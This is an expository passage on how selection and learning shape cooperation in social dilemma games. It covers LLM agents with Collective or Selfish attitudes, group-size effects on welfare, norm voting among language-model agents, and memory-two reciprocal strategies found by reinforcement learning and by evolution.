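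The games were a public goods game, a collective risk game in which half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster, and a common pool game in which overuse destroys a shared resource. The table gives averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest.

| Game | Collective users: groups of 4 | Collective users: groups of 64 | Welfare: groups of 4 | Welfare: groups of 64 |
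|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection, since a group of four is more likely to consist entirely of Collective users. But mutation alone would produce equal numbers of Collective and Selfish users, and selection shifted that balance towards Collective only in the common pool game, and only slightly. Imitation in that game mainly selected for a model, Gemini, which 84% of users ended up with. Welfare was high partly because Gemini's strategies preserved the resource in groups of four even when the attitude was Selfish.

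Random grouping alone also does not favour unconditional cooperators, because players with either attitude meet the same companions on average. Two other advantages of small groups may matter more. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half its contribution in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64. One player's choice also has more influence in a small group on strategies that respond to the number of cooperators. In a pair, a player can withhold help from a defector without also withholding it from cooperators, which is impossible in a large anonymous group.

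Other designs select among norms or moral types. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), language-model agents propose norms and vote, and the winning norm guides all agents in the next round. The group retains the norm even though no agent copies another's parameters. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) reports that selection consistently favoured cooperation in its simulations and that universal and reciprocal morality survived most reliably. Changing how demanding moral judgments were changed which moral type won.

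### A learned strategy that selection spreads

Learning can also discover a strategy that selection then spreads. Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find a reciprocal strategy that came to dominate evolving populations. According to Zheng and colleagues, Su's group named it memory-two bilateral reciprocity because it bases each move on the last two rounds. Two rounds between two players can unfold in 16 ways, which allows 65,536 deterministic strategies, compared with 16 strategies that remember only one round. Reinforcement learning let Su's group search this larger set without listing promising strategies in advance.

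As the strategy spread, it raised cooperation and average payoffs. Simulations and mathematical analysis supported its success. At this stage, individuals had to inherit only the finished strategy. Selection acted on individuals' payoffs, and cooperation spread through direct reciprocity without selection between groups.

Evolution can also find good memory-two strategies without reinforcement learning. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, populations of 1,000 started with random strategies, which evolved through mutation and comparisons between pairs of individuals. At a high mutation rate, memory-two strategies reached the maximum payoff in almost every game tested. Memory-one strategies fell short in some snowdrift games where players do best by taking turns.
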